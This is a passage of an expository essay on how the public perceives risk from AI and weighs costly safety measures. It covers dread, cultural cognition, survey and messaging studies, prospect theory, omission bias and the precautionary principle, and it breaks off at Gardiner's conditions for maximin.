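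In an economic analysis that accounted for other influences on road deaths, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2009) reached an even higher estimate, of up to 2,300. But Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) doubted that people avoiding flights explained the increase. They found that it was concentrated in the Northeast, where the attacks on New York had taken place, and that police there also charged more people with driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Stress near the site of the attacks fits that pattern better than avoidance of flying, which occurred across the country. Longer queues at airport security may also have led some people who weren't afraid of flying to drive instead.

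So the number of people who died because they feared flying remains uncertain. The episode still illustrates how people who avoid a hazard they dread can end up facing one with a higher measured risk. The resulting deaths are easy to overlook because each looks like an ordinary car crash.

### Averages, individuals and values

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought the early studies had greatly exaggerated how much dread and unknown risk explain. In those studies, Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard before looking for patterns, which removed the disagreement between people.

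| | Ann: dread, risk | Ben: dread, risk | Average: dread, risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 9, 3 | 3, 9 | 6, 6 |
| Pesticides | 7, 1 | 1, 7 | 4, 4 |

Across hazards, average dread and average perceived risk can rise together perfectly even if, for each hazard, the person who feels more dread sees less risk. Real data are less extreme, but Sjöberg (2000) reported in *Factors in Risk Perception* that dread and novelty explain only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' risk ratings, compared with as much as 80% of the variation in averages. Adding other features, such as whether people feel that a technology interferes with nature, improved the explanation. He also suspected that dread is often a result of thinking something is risky, not the cause.

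The comparison between hazards still holds despite his criticism. Lay people as a group fear nuclear power more than swimming, and the two factors describe that difference well. The factors are much worse at explaining why one neighbour fears nuclear power and another doesn't, and predicting support for an AI law requires explaining such differences between people.

A rival theory attributes those differences to people's values. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people focus on the dangers that threaten their preferred way of life. On this view, someone who distrusts big business worries about industrial pollution, while someone who values free enterprise worries more about government regulation. The law professor Dan Kahan developed the idea into the theory of cultural cognition, according to which people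 fit their factual beliefs about a risk to their group's values.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2009) studied how information affects opinions of an unfamiliar technology. They surveyed roughly 1,850 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Participants who received no information held similar opinions whatever their values. Among those who read a balanced account of possible risks and benefits, people with individualist values viewed nanotechnology more favourably than people with egalitarian values. Studies of climate change show a similar division, so better information about AI risk won't necessarily produce agreement.

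### Whether dread is an error

Sunstein and Slovic drew opposite lessons from much of the same evidence. Sunstein thinks much public fear is mistaken because people overrate dangers they can easily picture and neglect probability. He argues that a government that follows these fears will spend money on dramatic hazards when the same money could save more lives elsewhere. He would therefore give expert agencies and cost-benefit analysis a large role. He grants that fear is itself a harm, and that a government may sometimes have reason to calm it even when the danger is slight. He also doubts that labels such as "involuntary" mean much by themselves. Airline passengers choose to fly and many drivers have no other way to get to work, yet people tend to think of driving as the voluntary risk.

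Slovic replied that public attitudes contain wisdom as well as error. A death count leaves out who bears the risk and who gets the benefit, whether the victims could have protected themselves, and whether the deaths come one by one or all at once. People who consider these things are using a broader idea of risk than the experts, and correcting their estimates of the death toll won't change their minds. The League members' view of nuclear power supports him, since they ranked it as the greatest risk but gave it the lowest death toll in an average year.

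In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues argued that if disagreements about risk are partly disagreements about values, letting experts decide would exclude citizens' values from the decision. Sunstein replied that people with different values agree about most risks, and that where culture does shape factual beliefs, it can lead people into error like any other bias.

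Separating how bad a harm is from how likely it is resolves much of the dispute. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1% yearly chance of killing 10,000 people in a single town. The expected number of deaths is the same, but someone may reasonably think the second is worse because it would destroy a community and overwhelm its hospitals. Consent can matter too, as it did for the factory's neighbours in the earlier example. If a death that the victim never agreed to risk counts double, a measure that costs $900 per person is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of death by at least 4.5 in 100,000, instead of 9.

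None of these reasons justifies paying as much to remove a one-in-a-million risk as to remove a 1% risk. Dread can legitimately raise the value of preventing a harm, but it can't replace an estimate of the harm's probability. This principle is hard to apply to AI because experts' estimates differ so widely that nobody can easily show that a frightened person's estimate is too high.

### Perceived risk and support for AI rules

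The possible extinction of humanity by AI would presumably score close to the maximum for dread on Slovic's scales, because it is catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, and few people believe they could do anything about it. It is also new and poorly understood. But an AI system that suggests a recipe has none of the features of dread, and one that screens job applicants has only some. "AI" covers too many hazards to have a single position on these scales, so it matters which hazards survey respondents have in mind.

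Most people don't name AI when asked what is most likely to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) describes a survey in which people listed, without prompting, the three things they thought most likely to do so in the next 100 years. Only 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters, while 58% named climate change and 42% named nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

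People who perceive more risk from AI, in a broader sense, also tend to support restrictions more. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They measured perceived risk by how strongly people agreed, from 1 to 7, that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations. They controlled for age, politics, trust and other differences, and found that people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI down and 0.59 higher on support for banning certain advanced systems.

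On the seven-point scale, people who rated the risk about 1.6 points higher supported a slowdown about 0.8 points more and a ban almost a full point more. Trust had weaker effects. People who trusted the government to regulate AI supported both policies somewhat more, and people who trusted AI systems supported them somewhat less. Adding perceived risk to the analysis raised the share of variation in support that it explained to 46% for both policies, from roughly 28% for a slowdown and 20% for a ban.

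These are large effects for an opinion survey, but they don't show that dread causes people to want rules. Three of the four statements in the index are about harm in general, and average agreement was lower for the one about extinction (3.9) than for the others (4.4 to 5.1). People who agreed with one statement usually agreed with the rest, so the index can't separate fear of extinction from other worries. A general dislike of AI could also produce all of these answers, including the distrust and the wish for a ban, as the affect heuristic would predict.

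Perceived benefits matter at least as much as perceived risks when people judge AI overall. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable they found 71 possible developments, from AI in medical care to AI in warfare. Developments rated one standard deviation more beneficial were rated about 0.71 standard deviations more desirable, while those rated one standard deviation riskier were rated about 0.50 standard deviations less desirable. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference to desirability.

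Together, risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the variation in desirability. Sjöberg's objection applies here because the analysis compares developments rather than people, so it explains little about why individuals disagree. People can sensibly call a war fought by machines undesirable without expecting one, so the missing effect of likelihood isn't probability neglect. They would be neglecting probability only if they ignored the war's likelihood when deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

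### People who worry about many things

Some people may fear AI because they are worried in general. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analyzed an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults. They used a statistical method that looks for groups of people who answer alike, and settled on four groups based on answers to nine questions. Six of the questions asked about specific concerns such as bias, impersonation, misuse of personal data and lost jobs. The other three covered excitement about AI, trust in it, and whether its regulation goes far enough.

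| Group | Share of adults | Typical level of concern | Say regulation has not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Widely spread, often low | No clear majority |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 67% |

In the last column, people who were "very" concerned were much more likely to want more regulation than those who were "somewhat" concerned, but extremely concerned people were hardly more likely to want it than the "very" concerned. The question offered only three answers and didn't cover how strict the rules should be, so it could have missed a preference for stricter ones.

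Rafe and colleagues then compared the groups' opinions about road safety. The Extreme Alarm group considered speeding, drunk driving and other hazards in their communities more serious than the other groups did, though the Concerned Pragmatists were close behind. The other two groups were less troubled. The researchers interpret this as support for Douglas and Wildavsky's theory that a person's worldview shapes fears about unrelated hazards.

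The survey didn't measure worldviews, though, and party and ideology only weakly predicted which group a person belonged to. A simpler explanation is that some people choose strong answers to every question about danger. Two facts fit this explanation: the six concern questions used the same five-point scale, and the answers to them were more alike than the four groups could explain.

Drunk driving is an old and familiar danger, so unfamiliarity can't explain its link to AI. On self-driving cars, Moderate Skeptics favoured human drivers over AI more than the Extreme Alarm group did, even though the Extreme Alarm group was the most alarmed about AI. General worry therefore explains part of the concern about AI, but people still distinguish between uses of AI.

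### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that messages about lost jobs moved people more than messages about extinction, the opposite of what we would expect if dread drives demand for AI rules. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would get people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

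Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't connect extinction to anything in their own experience. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations. It also forced people to choose between messages and had no group that saw none, so the results rank the themes but don't show how much, if at all, an extinction message moves people. There is reason for caution about the winning theme too, because focus group participants cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

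In March 2026, the campaign research group Social Change Lab measured willingness to act more directly, in a British experiment. The 3,467 adults who took part read about different harms from AI. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the scores on an index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for lost jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. The researchers didn't test harm to children separately. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

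Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. Anger also affects judgements of risk differently from fear. When Jennifer Lerner and colleagues (2003) had Americans focus on either their fear or their anger about the September 2001 attacks, those who focused on anger estimated lower risks. A person can be angry about a data centre that raises her electricity bill, because she knows who built it and whom to complain to. The prospect of extinction may frighten her more but give her no obvious way to act.

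*Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* reports that the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because joining a march takes far more effort than signing a petition.

### Dread and the demand for AI rules

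The message tests don't refute Slovic's finding, because he compared how much regulation people wanted for different hazards, while the tests compared what would get people to act. Many people who want a rule never write to a politician about it. In an Opinium poll of British adults in 2026, 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. With opinion already so one-sided, a message about extinction has few people left to persuade, and it could still fail to move those who already agree to act.

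The harms that did well also share some features of dread. Someone who loses a job to AI, or lives beside a new data centre, suffers a harm she didn't choose and can't control, while other people take the profit. These complaints concern consent and fairness, much like the ones Starr and Slovic identified. Extinction has these features too, along with catastrophe and death, and still did worse. One likely reason is that many people don't believe it will happen. The League members could imagine a nuclear disaster because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. No published test has rated the messages themselves for dread, so this remains a guess.

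Other evidence suggests that messages about catastrophe can still be effective. In the American test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, even though they describe a highly dreaded harm. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the most compelling of its stories was about a single victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports. For messages about catastrophe, describing an individual victim may therefore matter more than citing something that has already happened.

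Warnings about extinction also seem to influence some people. Almost one in four respondents to the Opinium poll said they had cut down on AI or given it up because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. The true share is probably lower, because people are poor judges of why they changed a habit, and a question that supplies the reason encourages them to agree with it. Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants are better evidence. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* reports that stories about existential risk raised participants' concern about a catastrophe without lowering their concern about more immediate harms.

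People who think AI is dangerous are much more likely to want it restricted, but general worry, distrust, and anger about unfair costs may contribute as much to that as dread of a catastrophe. Bullock's survey is too broad to separate these influences, and nobody has yet shown that increasing people's dread of extinction increases their support for stricter rules.

This affects which safety measures win support. Judged by expected loss, the most valuable measures may be those that slightly lower the chance of a global disaster. But the public pushes harder for limits on data centres and for protecting children from chatbots, which would do little about engineered weapons or the theft of a model. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* proposes starting with the popular causes anyway, in the hope that they lead to testing, incident reports and independent oversight, which governments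 can later extend to the most powerful models. The post cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of concern for children and now covers far more, but concedes that the step from popular causes to rules for the most powerful models is the least proven part of the argument.

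## How people weigh a certain cost against an uncertain harm

People depart from expected loss even in choices about modest sums of money, so dread can't explain every departure. In one experiment, the typical participant thought a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for certain, although the expected loss is only $5. A 95% chance of losing $100 seemed only as bad as losing $84 for certain, although the expected loss is $95. Someone with these preferences would pay $6 to avoid the 5% chance but wouldn't pay $90 to avoid the 95% chance.

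The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain such choices. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised and quantified the theory. The figures above come from its analysis of choices made by 25 graduate students.

### Reference points and decision weights

Under prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now or what they expected to have. A loss counts for about twice as much as a gain of the same size. Students in one study would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they could otherwise win about $202.

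Suppose an AI company has told investors that its next model will come out in March, and its safety staff then ask for an extra month of tests. Managers will probably see that month's revenue as a loss. If the company had planned an April release from the start, they would hardly notice the missing revenue, though the company would earn the same amount.

Each further dollar lost hurts slightly less than the one before. With the students' median figures, a loss of $x$ dollars has the value

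$$-2.25\,x^{0.88}$$

so doubling a loss makes it feel about 1.84 times as bad.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, the numbers by which people seem to multiply the value of each outcome. Researchers infer the weights from choices, so a weight isn't a belief. Someone may know that a loss has a 1% chance and still choose as if the chance were 4%. For a single possible loss with probability $p$, the formula is

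$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\left(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}}$$

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.95 |

### A sure loss or a gamble

Take a sure loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100. The expected losses are equal. The factor 2.25 applies to both options, so it can be left out, and the sure loss then counts as 1. The gamble counts as

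$$0.040 \times 100^{0.88} \approx 2.3$$

It feels more than twice as bad, so people pay to avoid it. This is roughly the position of someone buying insurance.

Now take a sure loss of 1 and a 50% chance of losing 2. The expected losses are again equal, but the gamble counts as only

$$0.454 \times 2^{0.88} \approx 0.84$$

When people choose between a certain loss and a 50% chance of losing twice as much, they take the gamble. They do so because they give the 50% chance slightly less weight than it deserves, and because losing twice as much feels less than twice as bad.

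The students' answers fit this pattern well. When the probability of a loss was 10% or less, 80% of their answers were more cautious than the expected loss would justify. When it was 50% or more, 87% favoured gambling.

The exact weight of a 1% risk is less certain. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Their formula implies that a 1% chance of losing $200 is as bad as a sure loss of about $5, but the students' median answer was $3. For a 1% chance of losing $400, it implies about $10, and the median was $14. Both medians are above the expected losses of $2 and $4, so the students overweighted the risk, though by varying amounts. Below 1%, people may greatly overweight a probability or ignore it. The theory therefore can't predict whether a voter who hears of a one-in-a-million catastrophe will overreact to it or ignore it.

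### Reducing a risk without ending it

Halving a 1% risk lowers its decision weight from 0.040 to 0.025, a drop of about 37%. Eliminating the remaining 0.5% risk would remove the other 63%. People should therefore value a measure that eliminates a small risk much more than one that halves a risk twice as large, even though both cut the probability by the same amount.

| Change in the risk | Fall in probability | Fall in decision weight |
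|---|---|---|
| From 0.5% to zero | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| From 1% to 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| From 10% to 9.5% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| From 50% to 49.5% | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Under the break-even rule, all four cuts in risk are worth the same because only their size matters. Under prospect theory's weights, the cut that eliminates the risk is worth eight times as much as the cut from 50%.

People undervalue partial protection against a small risk compared with full protection, but they still give a cut from 1% to 0.5% about three times the weight that its probability justifies. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% would give a half-point cut less weight than its probability justifies. So the people most worried about AI may see the least value in a measure that reduces the danger slightly.

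### Insurance that might not pay

In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky tested people's dislike of partial protection with an unusual insurance policy. The customer pays half the normal premium. If the damage occurs, there is an even chance that she pays the other half and the insurer covers everything. Otherwise she gets her money back and bears the loss herself. They asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that ordinary insurance was only just worth its price to them, and 80% turned the new policy down. Yet a cautious person in that position should prefer it under expected utility theory, in which people multiply the satisfaction from each outcome by its actual probability.

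In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay $700 a year for full cover. If there was a 1% chance that the insurer would neither pay after a fire nor refund the premium, as could happen if it went bankrupt, the median fell to $500. Expected utility theory allows a drop only to about $693.

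Students considering car insurance also wanted a 30% discount to accept a 1% chance of non-payment, and professional money managers insuring an investment wanted 25%. Another survey asked 57 business students in Chicago about two policies, one with a 1% chance of not paying a claim and one that always paid 99% of the damage. The two policies pay out the same on average, but the median student wanted a 50% discount for the first and 5% for the second. People disliked the chance of having no protection when they needed it.

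Decision weights can explain much of this, but not with the formula above. The yearly probability of a fire that the insurer fails to cover is 1 in 20,000, far below the range that the formula fits, and using it there gives a discount of only about 5%. Wakker and colleagues used a different formula, which gives more weight to such tiny probabilities, and got a discount of 23%. The answers were also all hypothetical, and some respondents may have distrusted an insurer that draws lots to decide whether to pay.

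Most protection in daily life resembles this policy in that it makes a harm less likely without ruling it out. Wakker and colleagues give burglar alarms and new tyres as examples, and the same is true of every filter on an AI model. They add that ordinary insurance is never completely certain to pay either, though its sellers rarely mention this. If a developer publishes how often attackers get past its filter, the filter may look worse than a rival's filter whose failures nobody has counted.

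### The preference for zero risk

Other experiments tested directly whether people will pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it by the same amount. W. Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber (1987) asked shoppers how much more they would pay for a safer insecticide. To lower the risk of two kinds of poisoning from 15 to 10 in 10,000, they would pay an average of $1.04 more per bottle. To lower it from 5 in 10,000 to zero, they would pay $2.41 more.

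Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther (1993) found that some people would accept more illness to eliminate one risk. They described two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the clean-up plans each prevented six cases across both sites. Another prevented five, including all four at the second site. Although this plan prevented the fewest cases, 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others.

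People can have good reasons to want a risk eliminated. If a site is completely clean, the authorities can stop monitoring it and its neighbours can stop worrying. Some people might accept one case of cancer in exchange for those benefits, but the respondents had no information about them.

Wording can also make the same protection look complete or partial. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1982) described a vaccine that would halve a person's 20% risk of catching a disease. 40% of participants said they would take it when told that it protected half the people who received it, compared with 57% when told that it fully protected against one of two equally common strains. An AI company could likewise describe a filter as stopping one kind of attack entirely or as stopping some share of all attacks, and the first description would probably win more support.

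### Learning the odds from experience

In the experiments described so far, people read the odds before choosing. Outside experiments, people often have only their own experience to go on, and they then tend to give rare events too little weight.

Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003) had people choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons on a screen and see the result each time. One button always took away 3 points. The other took away 32 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. People pressed the risky button in 60% of the trials.

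*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared learning the odds from a description with learning them from experience. Half of the 100 students in Haifa read the odds. The others could press the button for each option as often as they liked, without consequences, before making one choice that counted.

| Way of learning the odds | Chose the sure loss of 3 | Chose the 10% chance of losing 32 |
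|---|---|---|
| Read a description | 64% | 36% |
| Sampled the outcomes | 28% | 72% |

Across six problems, the share of people choosing a given option differed between the two groups by an average of 36 percentage points. Small samples explain much of this gap. The median student drew about 15 times per problem, split between the two buttons. If a button has a 10% chance of a loss, seven draws from it will miss the loss 48% of the time ($0.9^7$). Across all the problems, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

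Craig Fox and Liat Hadar (2006) argued that the students' samples accounted for nearly all of the effect, and that people who never see a loss choose sensibly on the evidence they have. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, contend that people underweight rare events even apart from sampling error. A variation in which people were told the odds supports them. People could lose 1 for certain or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, and they started by taking the sure loss. After fewer than five rounds of seeing results, they switched to the gamble, although they still knew the odds.

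The difference between learning from descriptions and learning from experience has appeared in many experiments, which Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig review in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. The difference isn't always large. In an experiment reported in *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?*, 48% of choices made from descriptions were in line with overweighting rare events, compared with 43% of those made from experience.

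### A long run of harmless AI releases

Someone who has watched 50 AI models come out without a disaster has a sample of 50. If each release had carried a 6% chance of disaster, a clean record would be very unlikely:

$$0.94^{50} \approx 0.05$$

If each release had a 1% chance of causing harm, the same record would have a probability of about 60%. The observer can reasonably conclude that the risk per release was below 6%, but has learned little about whether it was 1% or nearly zero. The experiments suggest that many people would treat it as nearly zero.

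Past releases are also weaker evidence about the next release than past presses of a button with fixed odds are about the next press, because a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. And nobody can learn the risk of human extinction from experience, because anyone alive to judge it has never seen it happen.

Hertwig and colleagues describe a disagreement between doctors and parents about vaccination that may have a parallel in AI. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common vaccination. The doctor has read the same figure but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen it happen. Similarly, an engineer who has helped release a dozen models may give a described danger less weight than someone who has only read about it. The engineer also knows more about the technology, so a disagreement between the two wouldn't prove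 that either is biased.

An accident could reverse the effect of experience. Hertwig and colleagues also considered whether people rely too heavily on the most recent outcomes they have seen. If they do, support for safety measures should jump after an accident and fade as releases pass without incident. Near misses may not have this effect if a company's staff take them as proof that its safeguards work.

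### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

People often prefer a harm that follows from doing nothing to an equal or smaller harm that they cause by acting. Psychologists call this omission bias. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Most people would vaccinate their child only if the vaccine's risk was well below 9 in 10,000, and the average limit these people set was about 5 in 10,000.

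Later studies have had mixed results. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) suspected that part of the result came from how people were asked for a limit, and they found little sign of the bias when they asked about vaccination differently. Ritov and Baron (2004) replied with new data that still showed the bias on average, although some participants leaned toward acting instead.

The evidence is firmer for moral judgements. In a 1991 experiment, a tennis player knows that a certain food will make his opponent ill. He either recommends it or keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Participants thought recommending it was worse than keeping quiet, and Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) replicated this result. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger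 for judgements of blame and morality than for decisions, which Ritov and Baron had studied.

Whether omission bias favours AI safety measures depends on what people regard as the action. When a company decides whether to release a model, release is the action. The bias therefore favours delay, because releasing a dangerous model seems worse than holding back a useful one. For a legislator, passing a law is the action, so she may feel more responsible for patients who die because the law delayed a medical treatment than for victims of an attack that the law might have prevented.

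### Predictions for a costly AI safety measure

These findings can make people either more or less willing to accept the cost of a safety measure. Suppose a company could halve a 1% chance of a serious accident by delaying a model's release by a month. Someone who reads about the 1% chance in a newspaper will probably give it too much weight and support the delay. They would support it more strongly if it eliminated the risk. An engineer who has seen many releases go well will tend to give the same 1% chance too little weight and resent the delay.

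The company's managers might also gamble because they think a rival will probably overtake them anyway, which makes the delay a sure loss on top of a likely one. Prospect theory predicts that people in that position take risks to get back to where they started. Managers with a comfortable lead should be more willing to wait because they don't yet see themselves as losing.

No experiment described here measured how these tendencies combine, so the theory can't predict whether people will support a given measure. It does suggest that describing the risk in numbers should help a measure's supporters when the audience has only good past experience to judge by, and that planning the tests into the schedule from the start should make the delay feel less like a loss.

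Most of the evidence comes from experiments with small or imaginary stakes. Tversky and Kahneman used sums of up to $400 and paid every student $25 whatever they chose. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, a point was worth 2 cents, so the loss of 32 points came to 64 cents. The questions about house fires and the flu epidemic described serious harms, but participants did not face the consequences of their answers. None of the experiments involved a harm to society as a whole, or a decision made in a committee with lawyers and investors present.

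The basic patterns have held up well within those limits. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated most of the original results, often in weaker form. Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata (1991) tested larger stakes in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even then, the students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. Researchers can't easily repeat this test with losses, because they would have to take months of income from participants.

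## When precaution justifies the cost

When informed people disagree about a risk as widely as they do about AI, the break-even rule can't settle whether an expensive measure is worthwhile. Rules based on the precautionary principle allow action before anyone has proved harm, and governments have long used them for chemicals, medicines and the environment.

### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still reject a measure because it costs too much.

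The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) is a strong form of the principle that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on at a conference in Wisconsin. Under it, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect. The harm doesn't have to be serious, and the statement doesn't mention cost. The activity's proponents bear the burden of proof.

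*Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes shifting the burden of proof as requiring proponents to show safety to some agreed standard, where previously opponents had to show harm. Critics often overstate this as a demand that a company prove its product safe beyond any doubt. The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A company that may sell a product until someone proves it harmful has little reason to study its dangers.

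Unlike cost-benefit analysis, precaution lets a regulator act on a plausible danger without putting a number on its probability. It is also meant to prevent a loss, whereas insurance compensates people afterward, and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

### The argument and the objections to it

The usual argument for a precautionary rule rests on four claims: the harm may be grave and irreversible, nobody can estimate its probability well, proof may come too late, and the cost of acting is bearable.

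The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed why irreversible harm deserves extra weight, even from people who don't mind taking risks. Suppose a forest is worth $100 million as timber. Researchers will know within a year whether it contains a plant that makes the standing forest worth $160 million, and the chances are even. If it doesn't, the forest is worth something only as timber. An owner who had to decide today, once and for all, would cut it down, because the standing forest is worth only $80 million on average. If she can wait for the research, she gets $160 million half the time and $100 million otherwise:

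$$0.5 \times 160 + 0.5 \times 100 = 130$$

Waiting is worth $30 million more than cutting now, minus whatever the year's delay costs her. But doing nothing can be irreversible too. Greenhouse gases that countries emit while they wait for better evidence stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, and a patient who dies before a drug is approved can't benefit from it. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to choose whichever option keeps more choices open, which isn't always the restriction.

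One objection to the claim about probability is that people rarely know nothing about how likely an outcome is. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) gives the example of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. A government may have good grounds to think this would make a climate catastrophe less likely, even if it doesn't know by how much, and it would be foolish to ignore that judgement. Defenders of precaution also need such rough judgements, because otherwise any imaginable danger would justify a restriction. Most of them therefore require the danger to be scientifically plausible.

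The argument for precaution may not depend on ignorance of the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known exactly. That would answer the objection to precaution, but people would then have to agree on how much extra weight to give.

Proof of harm can come too late. By the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often impossible to prevent severe damage. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel compared such cases with alleged examples of excessive caution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found no regulation at all in many of the allegedly overcautious cases, and most of the rules he did find were mild and easy to reverse, like an American warning label for products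 containing saccharin. He concluded that regulators tend to act too late, because an activity's profits come soon and go to influential people while its harms are distant or uncertain.

This record may be lopsided because historians can count deaths from asbestos far more easily than deaths among patients waiting for a new drug. A ban also stops people from learning through use, which is how engineers have made many technologies safer.

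It can be equally hard to settle whether a cost is bearable. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) discussed an American plan to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would cost more than $200 million a year. In the worst case the old limit might be killing over 100 people a year, but the new one might save as few as six. Expensive rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. Researchers' estimates of this effect range from one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost to one for every $50 million, so the arsenic rule might cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, but the rule would cause more deaths than it prevents if the highest estimate of deaths is right and it saves only six people.

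### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argued that the strong form of the principle forbids every option and so "leads in no direction at all". A regulator who follows it must ban nuclear power because it might cause a catastrophe. But she must also forbid the ban, because without nuclear power the country will probably burn more coal, which also does harm. She can't approve a new drug quickly, because it may be dangerous, or slowly, because people may die without it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people look at one danger at a time, usually the newer or more vivid one.

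Sunstein's objection is a little unfair to the Wingspread group. When he quotes their statement, he drops the word "fully" from "not fully established" and leaves out the later sentence that requires people to examine all the alternatives, including no action. Anyone who examined them would notice the dangers of coal. But the group gave no method for choosing between two dangerous options, so the objection still has force.

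Other defenders reply that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal, and that most versions of the principle apply only to severe harm. Sunstein himself calls the weak form unobjectionable, and he would accept a revised principle that made governments take unlikely catastrophes seriously while weighing the risks of every option. The remaining dispute is over how to weigh those risks when their probabilities are unknown.

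### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) proposed a rule for a narrow set of cases. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is often too cautious. Suppose one option is worth either 7 or 6, and another is worth either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, because 6 is better than 5. But if the better outcome has a 99% chance in both cases, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

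Gardiner therefore thought maximin reasonable only when four conditions hold:

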